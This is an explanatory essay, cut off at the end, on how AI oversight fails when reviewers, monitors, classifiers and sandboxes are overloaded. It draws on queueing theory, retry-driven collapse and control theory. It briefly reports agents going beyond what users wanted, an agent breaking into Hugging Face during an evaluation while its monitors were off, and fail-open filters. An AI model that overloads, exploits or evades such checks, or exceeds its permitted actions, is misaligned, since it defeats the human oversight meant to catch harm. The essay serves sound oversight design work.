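# How AI oversight fails when its capacity is exceeded

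## What it means for oversight to reach its capacity

AI oversight is the set of checks people use to notice and stop harmful behaviour by an AI system. Much of it now concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Every check takes time, attention or computing power, so each can handle only a limited amount of work. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check an agent's action properly, and so can check 20 an hour, but 22 arrive every hour. Over an eight-hour day, 176 actions arrive and the reviewer has time to check 160. The protection the reviewer provides depends on what happens to the other 16.

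Companies that build or use agents rely on five main kinds of check, and the unit of capacity differs from one to the next.

- **Human reviewers** approve or reject an agent's actions, or read records of its work afterwards. Their capacity is a number of items per hour.
- **Monitors** are models or programs that read an agent's actions or transcripts (the written record of a session) and flag suspicious ones. Their capacity is the number of transcripts they can read in a given period.
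- **Safety classifiers** are models that judge whether an input or output is prohibited and can block it. They work alongside refusal training, which teaches the main model to decline harmful requests. Two quantities matter here: the length of input that these defences can handle, and the number of attempts they withstand before one gets through.
- **Rate limiters** cap the number of requests that a user or program may send in a given period, and that number is their capacity. When subscribers to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, use up their allowance, Anthropic blocks further requests until a stated reset time.
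- **Sandboxes** are closed-off computing environments in which an agent can work without reaching anything outside. Their capacity is the number of runs they can contain. In Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code's settings, permission checks determine whether an action needs approval, while the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs.

### Load, capacity and saturation

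Load is the amount of work that arrives at a check per unit of time. Capacity is the greatest load the check can handle at its stated accuracy and speed. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 500 times an hour therefore doesn't have a capacity of 500 an hour unless those reviews meet the stated accuracy. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, approval becomes "largely formal" unless the reviewer has useful evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical means to change what happens. Of these, overload first reduces the time available to weigh evidence.

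The gap between normal load and capacity is headroom. Saturation is the state in which load has reached or passed capacity, and it can begin without any extra work arriving. In *Invisible Trade-Offs and Visible Consequences*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2019) points out that overload can come from a rise in input, a fall in the capacity to process it, or both. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each action can handle 20 an hour, so receiving 18 leaves some headroom. If the agents start to produce more complicated actions that take three and a half minutes each, capacity drops to about 17 and the headroom is gone. Fatigue can have the same effect. *Workload (OGHFA BN)*, a briefing note on human factors in aviation, describes workload as rising with time on task even when the tasks stay the same. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, warns that workload can rise gradually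 as an employer adds new activities, and advises employers to assess it for emergencies as well as for normal running.

Oversight can degrade gracefully or fail abruptly beyond its saturation point, wherever that point lies. In graceful degradation, protection declines roughly in proportion to the excess load. Failure is abrupt when a small increase in load causes a large loss of protection. If 22 actions arrive in an hour and a reviewer who can check 20 skips two at random, a harmful action has a 9% chance of going unseen. At 25 arrivals an hour, the chance is 20%. This decline is graceful, although the figures hold only if the skipped actions are no more dangerous than the rest. If the approval software instead crashes at 22 actions an hour and the agents carry on without it, the same small excess removes all of the protection.

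Engineers have drawn this contrast for other kinds of system. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, use "brittle" for systems that show a "sudden and steep decline in performance", for instance when an input passes its specified limit. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), on agents that act in physical settings, defines "stress capacity" as the largest level of stress at which a system still performs acceptably, and maps how the system's operating margin changes as stress rises. Both measurements are useful for oversight, because two checks with the same capacity can behave differently when the load exceeds it by 10%.

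### Where the excess work goes

There are four things that can happen to work beyond a check's capacity. The table applies each to the reviewer's eight-hour day.

| What happens to the excess | Result after eight hours | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 16 actions in a backlog | A growing queue, stalled agents |
| It is blocked | 16 actions stopped without a review | Errors, refusals, complaints |
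| It passes unchecked | 16 actions that nobody looked at | A gap in the records, if anyone logs skipped checks |
| Everything gets a less careful check | 176 actions reviewed in 2 minutes 44 seconds each | 176 completed reviews |

People respond to too much information in much the same ways. Hollnagel, drawing on J. G. Miller's 1960 work, describes seven responses. Queuing means letting input wait. Filtering and omission leave some of it unexamined. Reduced precision means scanning everything superficially, and cutting categories means sorting it more crudely, in the extreme into "safe" and "risky". Decentralisation raises capacity by bringing in extra help, and escape means abandoning the task. Blocking is not on the list, presumably because a person with a full inbox cannot stop other people from writing, but a check that stands between an agent and its next action can block that action.

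Hollnagel calls queuing "the triumph of hope over experience". A backlog clears only if load later falls below capacity, and he expects some filtering even when someone eventually gets to the queued items. If load never falls, queuing only postpones a choice among the other three outcomes. Queuing also protects against harm only if the action is held until someone reviews it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" when an agent has already committed an irreversible action before asking. A backlog of transcripts from finished sessions may therefore record harm that has already happened.

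Designers often decide in advance whether excess work gets blocked or passes unchecked. A check fails closed if it stops or holds items it cannot examine, and it fails open if it lets them through. Both designs are in commercial use. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or cannot finish in time, the user's request still completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, so a developer can tell that the filter did not run only by finding an error message in the detailed results.

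In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The mode fails closed, meaning that it denies an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict. It can also deny an action when the conversation outgrows the classifier's context window, the most text the classifier can take in at once. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lets its customers choose how its moderation feature fails. The feature sends text to a Microsoft safety service and by default waits five seconds for an answer. If none comes, it rejects the request unless the customer has turned on a setting named "Fail Open", which lets the request through without moderation.

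Time limits of this kind can turn a modest overload into an abrupt failure. When an overloaded filter slows down, every request behind it may run past the limit, not only the excess. A filter that fails open then lets them all through, while one that fails closed keeps its protection but stops all the work, which gives its owners a strong reason to loosen it. Designers can also escalate difficult cases to a person. For example, after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then takes over the checking, but also has limited capacity.

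Less careful checking is the hardest of the four outcomes to detect from outside. A growing backlog shows up as delay, a blocked action shows up as an error, and even Microsoft's unfiltered requests leave a trace, but a hurried approval looks the same in the log as a careful one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the program's permission prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure alone cannot establish how much attention users paid, because careful reviewers of a well-behaved agent would accept most prompts too.

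The usual measures of success can improve as scrutiny declines, since a reviewer who skims raises throughput. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises agent developers for judging their systems largely by task outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput, and for treating human oversight as a separate matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, time and mental load, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". Detection is the most direct test of these, and measuring it requires cases where the evaluator already knows the right answer.

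### Saturation, deception and misconfiguration

An overseer can miss harm without being overloaded. It may have had plenty of time and still been fooled or judged wrongly. Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A lighter load would not have changed those verdicts. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages from what the classifier reads, so that the agent cannot talk it into a wrong decision. This defence against deception would not help an overworked reviewer.

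Other safeguards fail because someone misconfigured them or switched them off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the public account summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors were not running during the evaluations, so extra capacity would not have helped.

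The three can be told apart by asking whether the same check would have caught the same item on a quiet day, with everything else unchanged. If so, the failure was saturation. If the check would still have missed the item, the cause depends on whether it was running as its designers intended. If it was, the overseer was deceived or mistaken; if not, the check was misconfigured. This test applies to every incident in the sections that follow. The distinction matters in practice because hiring more reviewers remedies only saturation.

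Some failures combine saturation with another cause. When an overloaded filter fails open, it skips the check because it is saturated, and it lets the item through because it was configured to. An attacker may also cause the overload on purpose. This still counts as saturation, because the attack would fail against a check with enough capacity. Overload can also lead people to turn a safeguard off. Anthropic describes users who escape approval fatigue by starting Claude Code with an option that disables its permission prompts. An investigator who looked only at the settings would see that the safeguard was disabled, but not that overload was the reason.

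### Saturation before any visible failure

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define "oversight saturation" as a state in which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention. The study, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, was published on 10 August 2026. It is the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape*.

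Reid and colleagues distinguish the failure of oversight from the condition that leads to it. The condition is that agents act faster, and at greater scale, than people can meaningfully scrutinise, and it worsens as an organisation adds agents. An organisation can still operate successfully in this condition. The failure begins when human scrutiny breaks down, and Reid and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Reviewers come to trust automated outputs too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task (automation bias). Repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. They may then disengage, and over time they can lose the skills the job requires. Losing these skills lowers a reviewer's capacity, so the overload can continue even after the load returns to its old level.

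Their term is narrower than saturation as defined above, because it covers only human attention and focuses on less careful checking. A review desk that holds every excess action in a queue is saturated in the general sense, but its reviewers may be as careful as ever. Reid and colleagues treat illegibility as a separate failure, in which the record of a decision is scattered across many agents and a reviewer struggles to piece it together. Illegibility also reduces capacity, since a record that takes twice as long to understand halves the number that a reviewer can check.

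Their most important claim is that oversight saturation can be active "long before any specific system failure passes through". They base it on mechanisms they call well studied, but don't measure how many organisations are in this state. Simple arithmetic still makes the claim plausible. Suppose that one agent action in 10,000 is seriously harmful and a reviewer receives 176 actions a day. A seriously harmful action then reaches the reviewer about once every 57 working days. A reviewer who stopped reading on the first morning could therefore approve everything for nearly three months, on average, before approving a seriously harmful action. Until then, the records would show a full set of approvals and no incidents. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer has spare capacity, especially when harmful actions are rare.

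## How queues and retries turn overload into delay or collapse

When excess work waits in a queue, delay better indicates how much spare capacity remains than a clean record does. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates delay to load and explains why a review desk can run hours late even when its load is below capacity.

### The simplest queue

In the simplest model, items arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one server deals with them in turn at an average rate μ. As long as λ is below μ, the average time from an item's arrival to its decision is

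T = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula follows from two equations. A new arrival finds an average of L items ahead of it. Each item, including the new one, takes 1/μ, so T = (L + 1)/μ. L also equals λT, because the number of items present is their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one stays. Replacing L with λT in the first equation and solving for T gives the result.

For a reviewer who checks 20 actions an hour, μ is 20.

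| Arrivals per hour | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number of actions at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 1 hour | 19 |
| 19.8 | 5 hours | 99 |
| 22 | No stable average | Grows by 2 an hour |

Going from 10 arrivals an hour to 18 adds 24 minutes to the average delay, while going from 19 to 19.8 adds four hours. Delays occur even below capacity because random arrivals bunch together and a reviewer can't save idle time for the next rush. If actions arrived at exactly even intervals and each took exactly three minutes to review, none would wait, even at 19.8 an hour.

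The model makes strong assumptions. Arrivals are independent of one another and of the length of the queue. The time each check takes is random, with many short checks and a few very long ones. The reviewer works steadily and never tires, the queue has unlimited room, and nothing leaves it without a decision. The averages describe a queue that has run at the same load for a long time. If the reviewer started each morning with an empty queue, the delay at 19.8 arrivals an hour would be much shorter than five hours, because an eight-hour day is too short for the full backlog to build up.

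When arrivals exceed capacity, randomness matters less, and the backlog grows on average by the difference between the two rates. After eight hours at 22 arrivals an hour, the backlog is 16 actions, so a new arrival has 48 minutes of work ahead of it. If the load then drops to 18 an hour, the reviewer needs another eight hours to clear the backlog.

### Teams, bursts and uneven work

Escalations wait less when several reviewers share one queue, because any free reviewer can take the next one. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, applies the standard formula for this case to escalations. The average wait before a check begins is P/(cμ − λ), where c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of checks each can complete per hour, λ is the number of arrivals per hour, and P is the probability that a new arrival finds all the reviewers busy. For ten reviewers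 who each handle 20 an hour, the average wait is about two minutes at 180 arrivals an hour, or 90% load, compared with 27 minutes for one reviewer at the same load. At 99% load, the team's wait is about 29 minutes. A team can therefore run closer to capacity before delays become long, but its delay then multiplies faster, and above 200 arrivals an hour its backlog also grows without limit.

Staffing also depends on the rule for what gets escalated. A stricter rule sends more cases to people, which raises λ, so *SARC* treats the rule and the number of reviewers as a single decision. Hiring may only postpone saturation. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that in institutions that must review AI-made submissions, such as patent offices and courts, hiring raises capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound. Suppose the load starts at 10 cases an hour and grows by 5% a month. One reviewer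 reaches saturation after about 14 months. Adding a second reviewer delays saturation by another 14 months, and adding a third delays it by about eight more.

Bursts lengthen the wait even when the average load stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who review AI output, and write the average wait as the product of three factors:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average check time

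Here ρ is λ/μ, the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much the length of a check varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). In the simplest queue c² is 1, so at 18 arrivals an hour the wait is 9 × 1 × 3 minutes, or 27 minutes. A standard approximation for bursty arrivals replaces the 1 in the formula's middle factor with a similar measure for the gaps between arrivals. If that measure is 4, as it might be when many agents start work together, the wait rises to about 68 minutes, even though arrivals still average 18 an hour.

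Variation in how long tasks take has the same effect. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but some errors escape review and later need long repairs. By their formula, if a team receives 0.6 tasks an hour, the average wait would rise from about 50 minutes to an hour, even though the typical task is faster. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the reduction in average time outweighs the extra variation, and the wait is shorter with AI.

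Load and danger may also rise together. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a system that decides easy cases automatically and escalates risky ones to a team of experts. If the AI becomes less reliable, a cautious operator escalates more cases, so the experts' queue fills when the organisation most needs them. In their model, the best policy escalates more during an unreliable period but less as the backlog grows. They also prove that under some combinations of load and unreliability, any policy that meets the safety standard makes the queue grow without end. This result applies to their model, and they don't measure how close real teams come to those conditions.

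### One overload under four rules

The effect of 22 arrivals an hour on a capacity of 20 depends on what happens to the excess.

If the excess passes unchecked, the reviewer still checks 20 actions out of every 22. The unchecked share is

1 − μ/λ

which is again 9% at 22 arrivals an hour and reaches 50% at 40. It starts from zero at capacity and rises without a jump. The formula assumes that enough actions wait at the desk to keep the reviewer busy through quiet spells. If no action can wait at all, and each one that arrives while the reviewer is busy goes straight through, the unchecked share is λ/(λ + μ). That is a third at only 10 arrivals an hour. An organisation whose agents can't pause therefore gets much less protection than its reviewers' capacity suggests.

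If the desk instead blocks the actions it has no capacity to check, the same 9% of actions stop, and no harmful action gets through unchecked. The blocked work is lost, and the loss stays at 9% only if the agents accept the refusal and do not ask again.

Hurried checking can also produce a gradual decline. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer of the remaining errors. Suppose that, under this assumption, three minutes of checking catches 95% of harmful actions and unlimited time would catch them all. A reviewer who divides an hour equally among all the actions then catches about 93% of the harmful ones when there are 22 actions to check, and about 78% when there are 40. Spending three minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen actions would catch 86% of the harmful actions out of 22, and 48% out of 40. On these assumptions, checking every action quickly catches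 more than checking only some of them carefully. The result reverses if the quick checks are too short to be useful, for example because the reviewer needs two minutes just to understand the task.

Reviewers may not spread their time evenly, though. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer skips every draft whose apparent risk of error is below θ/(κK). K is the harm from a missed error, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the burden of using a unit of review time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. Congestion raises θ, so the reviewer skips more drafts. In a worked example where risky drafts become more common, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Before the change, the reviewer would check a draft with a 25% chance of containing an error, but afterward would skip it. The model doesn't include fatigue or carelessness, so the extra skipping comes from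 the higher θ.

If the excess actions wait in a queue, protection remains complete at first, provided the agent holds each action until the reviewer decides. Delay grows by about six minutes for every hour of overload. The outcome changes when decisions have a deadline. *SARC* gives the example of a purchase order of €50,000 or more, which the system holds for up to 600 seconds and then denies if nobody has decided. Suppose the desk uses this ten-minute limit and the reviewer always takes the oldest action, even if its limit has passed. Ignoring random variation, the delay reaches ten minutes after 70 minutes of overload. From then on, the reviewer decides every action too late, despite working at full speed.

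A 10% overload can therefore remove 9% of the protection, or all of it if the desk fails open, allowing any action still unreviewed when the time limit passes. *SARC* requires the desk to fail closed, blocking the action, because allowing it would suspend the escalation rule whenever the reviewers were busy.

Whether the change looks gradual or sudden also depends on what people measure. The number of completed reviews stays at 20 an hour before and after decisions start missing their deadlines. Average delay starts rising while the load is still well below capacity, but the share of decisions made in time drops to zero within a little over an hour.

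### Congestion collapse

All of these calculations treat load as external, but in many systems delay adds to the load because senders who get no answer repeat their requests. This happened on the Internet in October 1986, when data throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the problem to how computers decided when to resend data.

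A computer sending data over the Internet splits it into packets and waits for the receiver to acknowledge each one. If no acknowledgement arrives within a time limit, the sender assumes the network has lost the packet and sends another copy. The usual advice at the time was to set the limit at twice the average round-trip time. But as load approaches capacity, both the average round-trip time and its variation grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), as in the review queue. Jacobson calculated that round-trip times would vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% load. A limit of twice the average could cope with loads of at most 30%.

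Above that level, senders began to resend packets that were only late. The copies used capacity the network was already short of, which delayed other packets and caused more resending. Jacobson compared this to pouring gasoline on a fire. In one recorded connection that began with a large burst, only 35% of the available bandwidth carried useful data. Resent packets used the rest, and one stretch of data was sent five times.

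Jacobson described the feedback with an equation. The load in each interval is the new traffic, N, plus γ times the previous interval's load, where γ covers leftover traffic and the resending it causes. If γ is 0.5, the load settles at twice N, and if γ is 0.9, at ten times N. When γ is above 1, the load grows exponentially even if new traffic stays constant. The network recovers only if senders cut back at least as fast as the queue grows. He and his colleague Mike Karels therefore changed the software so that senders allowed for variation in the round trip, waited longer after each failed attempt, and halved the data in transit whenever a packet went missing.

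Recovery is slow even when senders behave well. Jacobson notes that the time to clear a queue grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the load, so clearing one takes 25 times as long at 90% load as at 50%.

### Failures that outlast their cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, treated congestion collapse as one kind of metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the shock ends. The event that starts the failure is called the trigger, and the process that keeps it going, such as resending, is called a sustaining loop. Brooker (2021) thought, as he wrote on his blog, that the paper overstated its novelty, because problems of this kind were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

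A small simulation shows that removing the trigger isn't always enough. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues modelled a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received five. Its client resent any request that went unanswered for five seconds, up to five times. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered within the next half hour when its queue had room for 35 requests, but not when it had room for 150.

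A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to work through, so every request passes its five-second limit before its turn comes. The client keeps resending, and five new requests a second can turn into as many as 30, three times what the server can handle, which keeps it overloaded even after the original surge ends. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so answers arrive within the limit and the client stops resending. The larger queue is less safe here because it holds requests until answering them is useless.

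For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and drew on an inside account from Twitter. They identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. Because the researchers were looking for this pattern and some reports gave few details, the count doesn't show how often overloads end this way.

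To measure how sharp the boundary can be, they ran a database at about 6,200 successful requests a second and briefly took away most of its main server's processing power. Clients retried a request up to four times, each time after three seconds without an answer.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
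| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Did not recover |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 4,200 a second | Recovered |

A disruption that caused a brief slowdown in one run caused a lasting collapse in another when it went on for one more second. In the run that collapsed, attempted requests climbed to about 20,000 a second while useful work fell by about 90%, to 600 requests a second.

Huang and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such a failure. A system will always recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load stays below a safe level, which is normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the sustaining loop can multiply load or shrink capacity. If clients may resend twice, each request can become three, so the safe load is a third of capacity. Staying below that level would leave two-thirds of the equipment idle. Huang and colleagues say operators knowingly run above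 it because doing so is much more efficient.

The loop can also work by reducing capacity. At Twitter, a longer queue used more memory, so the software spent more time clearing memory and less on requests, which lengthened the queue again. The success rate stopped falling only after operators cut the load far enough, and it stayed below its target until they restarted the service. A review desk could behave similarly if reviewers with a long backlog spent their time sorting it and answering questions about delays.

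A large AWS outage in October 2025 followed the same sequence. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how a software defect cut off access to one of the cloud company's main databases late on 19 October. Engineers repaired the defect's effects by 2:25 the next morning. By then, the program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its "leases", the registrations a server needs before it can host new customers' machines. The program had so many leases to renew that renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. It made no progress until 4:14, when engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system. It had restored all the leases by 5:28, three hours after the repair.

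Later that morning the overload spread to a safeguard, the automatic health checks AWS uses to take faulty servers out of service. Delays elsewhere made healthy servers fail these checks on and off. The changing results overloaded the checking system, which automatically removed working capacity. At 9:36 AWS engineers turned off the automatic removal to bring the healthy servers back.

Researchers disagree about whether overload explains these failures. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) call it a symptom in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. They simulated a server that could process 35 requests per step and received 30, and a large enough surge left it with a growing backlog. Serving original requests before repeated ones can prevent the failure without reducing load, so they attribute it to the order of work and the way the parts interact. They also report a failure on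 a gaming platform that appeared as swings in the number of active servers, without lasting congestion. The two explanations can both hold for a review queue, because repeated requests create the excess and the order in which the reviewer takes requests determines how much of the work is still useful.

### The conditions for an abrupt failure

The same factors can cause a review desk to collapse even if it normally runs at half its capacity. Suppose 10 actions arrive each hour and the reviewer can check 20. An agent that gets no answer within 30 minutes resubmits its request, up to twice, and gives up after 90 minutes. The reviewer takes requests in order and cannot tell repeats from new ones.

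If the reviewer leaves for 20 minutes, they return to about three waiting actions and clear them quickly. If they leave for two hours, they return to 45 requests, of which 20 are original actions and 25 are repeats. Clearing that queue would take two and a quarter hours, so each new action expires before its turn. The agents now send 30 requests an hour and the backlog grows by 10 an hour, so the reviewer never decides a new action in time. This example is hypothetical, and the recorded collapses above come from computer networks and cloud services. Human reviewers might notice the repeats and discard the backlog, but software that reads requests strictly in order would not.

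Three conditions combine to produce this result:

- **Little headroom.** The gap has to be judged against the load after resending. At six actions an hour, even three requests for every action make only 18, and the desk recovers. At 10 it has twice the capacity it needs on a normal day and still too little after a long interruption.
- **Work wasted on expired items.** If the reviewer could skip requests that had passed their limit, a form of load shedding, the remaining checks would again produce decisions in time. Without that, a desk can lose all of its useful output while an overload lasts, even if nobody resends anything.
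- **Load that rises with delay.** If the agents never resubmitted, the two-hour absence would leave 20 actions, and the reviewer would clear them in about two hours. Resending is what lets the failure continue after its cause has gone. Any client that repeats an unanswered request can supply this extra load, including a stalled robotaxi waiting for remote staff, if its software is set to ask again.

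## Control theory: when corrective action reaches its limit

Some problems grow while they wait to be fixed, unlike items in a queue without retries, which pile up but don't individually get bigger. If AI agents keep building on a faulty piece of code, one fault can become several before anyone fixes it. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes on target, shows when a limited corrective effort can still catch up with a growing problem.

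A feedback controller measures the error (the gap between a system's actual state and its target), applies a correction, and measures again. A thermostat does this with a heater, and an autopilot does it with the movable surfaces on an aircraft's wings and tail. Oversight is also a feedback loop when people look for harmful behaviour, correct it, and look again.

The device that applies the correction, such as the heater, is called an actuator, and every actuator has a maximum output. Actuator saturation begins when the controller commands more than that maximum. The actuator then stays at its maximum however much the error grows, so engineers say that the feedback loop is open. *PID Windup*, a teaching module from the software company Calerga, describes the loop as "broken" at this point.

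### The largest recoverable error

Let x be the error and suppose that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u

Here a measures how strongly the error feeds on itself and u is the correction, which cannot exceed U in size. If a is above zero, an uncorrected error grows exponentially. The best response to a positive error is to push back at full strength, so that u = −U. The error then shrinks only if ax is smaller than U, which means

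x < U/a

Above that value, the error grows faster than the strongest correction can reduce it, and its growth accelerates. The same limit applies to negative errors, with the signs reversed. A more sophisticated controller can't overcome this limit, because the limit is calculated for the strongest possible correction.

Take a = 0.5 per hour and U = 10, which puts the limit at 20. An error of 19 would grow by 9.5 an hour on its own, but the correction removes 10, so the error starts to fall, slowly at first. It reaches zero after six hours. An error of 21 grows by 10.5 an hour against the same correction. It reaches about 40 after six hours and 168 after ten, and never stops growing. Under full correction, the solution of the equation is

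x(t) = U/a + (x₀ − U/a)eᵃᵗ

where x₀ is the starting error. The distance from the limit therefore grows exponentially on both sides of it.

Delay lowers the limit. If nobody corrects the error for the first hour, it grows by 65%, so the largest initial error that can still be brought back is about 12. A steady outside disturbance also lowers the limit, because cancelling the disturbance uses up part of the correction. If the disturbance adds 5 an hour, only half of U remains to correct the error, and the limit falls from 20 to 10.

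If a is below zero, however, errors fade on their own, and no error is too large to recover from. With a = −0.5 and the same maximum correction, an error of 21 disappears in about 1.4 hours and an error of 1,000 in about eight. A stronger actuator would shorten these times. Engineers can avoid saturation in such systems by making every correction gentle. Braslavsky and Middleton, in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, call this a useful technique for stable systems but warn that it causes problems in unstable ones.

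The one-variable result is a simple case of a more general theorem. In *Respect the Unstable*, Gunter Stein (2003) explains that no controller with limited strength can stabilise an unstable linear system from every starting point. At least one direction of error grows on its own, and if the error in that direction is large enough, it keeps growing even under the strongest correction the controller can apply. Stein adds that the same is true when the limit is on how fast the correction can change.

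Stein illustrates the difficulty with a broomstick balanced on a hand. A long stick is easy to balance, but a short one falls too quickly for a person to react. For aircraft, he suggests that the control equipment should respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows. On the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, it responded less than seven times as fast. No design team found a controller that met the usual stability margins, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption.

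### Integrator windup

Saturation can also cause trouble after it ends. Many controllers respond to a running total of past errors as well as to the current error, because the total helps remove small, persistent errors. Engineers call the part that keeps this total an integrator, and it belongs to a standard method called PID control. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 industrial controllers in which 97% of those used for regulation relied on PID.

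During saturation the total keeps rising even though the actuator has nothing more to give. This is integrator windup. Consider a heater that sets its power by the running total alone:

1. Someone leaves a window open, and the room stays 5 degrees below its target with the heater at full power.
2. The controller adds 5 to the total every minute. After an hour the total is 300 above the level that calls for full power.
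3. Someone closes the window and the room warms to its target. The total is still far too high, so the heater stays at full power and the room overshoots.
4. The total falls only while the room is too warm. If the room is 5 degrees too warm, another hour passes before the heater begins to turn down.

A real controller would also respond to the current error, which would shorten the overshoot.

One remedy is conditional integration, which an overview by the engineering association IEEE describes as halting the integrator during saturation. In the example, the total would stop rising once the heater reached full power, and the heater would begin to turn down as soon as the room passed its target. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 10B* notes that such anti-windup methods prevent overshoot and oscillation but do not remove the slower response, which is a physical limit of the actuator, here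 the heater.

An escalation rule could wind up in a similar way. Suppose an organisation makes the rule stricter every week that missed incidents stay above a target. If its reviewers are already saturated, the extra escalations don't catch any more incidents, so the rule keeps tightening. When the load drops, the reviewers still face a rule that has been tightened for months. The equivalent of conditional integration would be to stop tightening the rule whenever reviewers are saturated.

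### Rate saturation and the Gripen crashes

Actuators also have a maximum speed. Suppose a control surface can turn by at most 50 degrees a second, and the pilot commands it to move from 20 degrees up to 20 degrees down, which takes 0.8 seconds. If the pilot reverses the command after half a second, the surface has not yet reached 20 degrees down. The correction can then arrive so late that it pushes the aircraft further in the direction it is already moving.

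Stein shows how abruptly this can lead to a loss of control. In a simulation of the X-29 that limited how fast its control surfaces could move, the aircraft responded in proportion to small commands. Larger commands brought the surfaces to their maximum speed, and "with very little additional command" the aircraft diverged.

Rate saturation played a part in two crashes of the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable by design and relies on computers to keep it steady. A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989. According to Stein, investigators attributed the accident to unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators, and engineers redesigned the control software. On 8 August 1993, another Gripen flown by the same pilot crashed for similar reasons during a display over central Stockholm. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, mostly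 minor.

In *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), Sweden's accident investigation board, SHK, reconstructed the second crash from the aircraft's recorders. As the pilot came out of a slow turn at a height of about 270 metres, he briefly moved the stick fully to the right. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees past level, and he corrected left and forward. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and as the delay between the stick and the aircraft's response grew, the pilot's corrections fed an oscillation.

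When he pulled back on the stick to level out, the delays meant that the stabilising system was also pushing the nose up. The nose rose faster than the surfaces could move to stop it, and the aircraft stalled. It had become uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after he began to leave the turn.

The pilot and the stabilising system shared control surfaces. SHK concluded that an unstable aircraft must always keep some control capacity free for stabilisation, but the Gripen's design let the pilot's commands use it up. Saab, the manufacturer, already knew that the aircraft could stall in this way, but had judged the margin sufficient because it assumed that pilots would not steer in a way that caused such a stall. SHK found that judgement reasonable, but thought that Saab should have done a deeper analysis given what it knew about oscillations.

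The control software included a warning for surfaces moving at their maximum speed. The software delayed all warnings by about one second to reduce false alarms from certain sensors, and nobody had analysed how the delay would affect each one. The pilot saw the maximum-speed warning only after he had lost control. A few months earlier, evaluators had found the same warning distracting during hard manoeuvres in which the aircraft still handled well, and had recommended lowering its level or removing it.

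SHK calls this sudden loss of control a "cliff-effect". The Gripen normally flew well right up to its limit and gave the pilot few physical cues of how close it was. In Saab's landing simulations, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time moving at their maximum speed. An actuator's average use can therefore be low even when short periods of saturation are dangerous.

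### Reserves that run out

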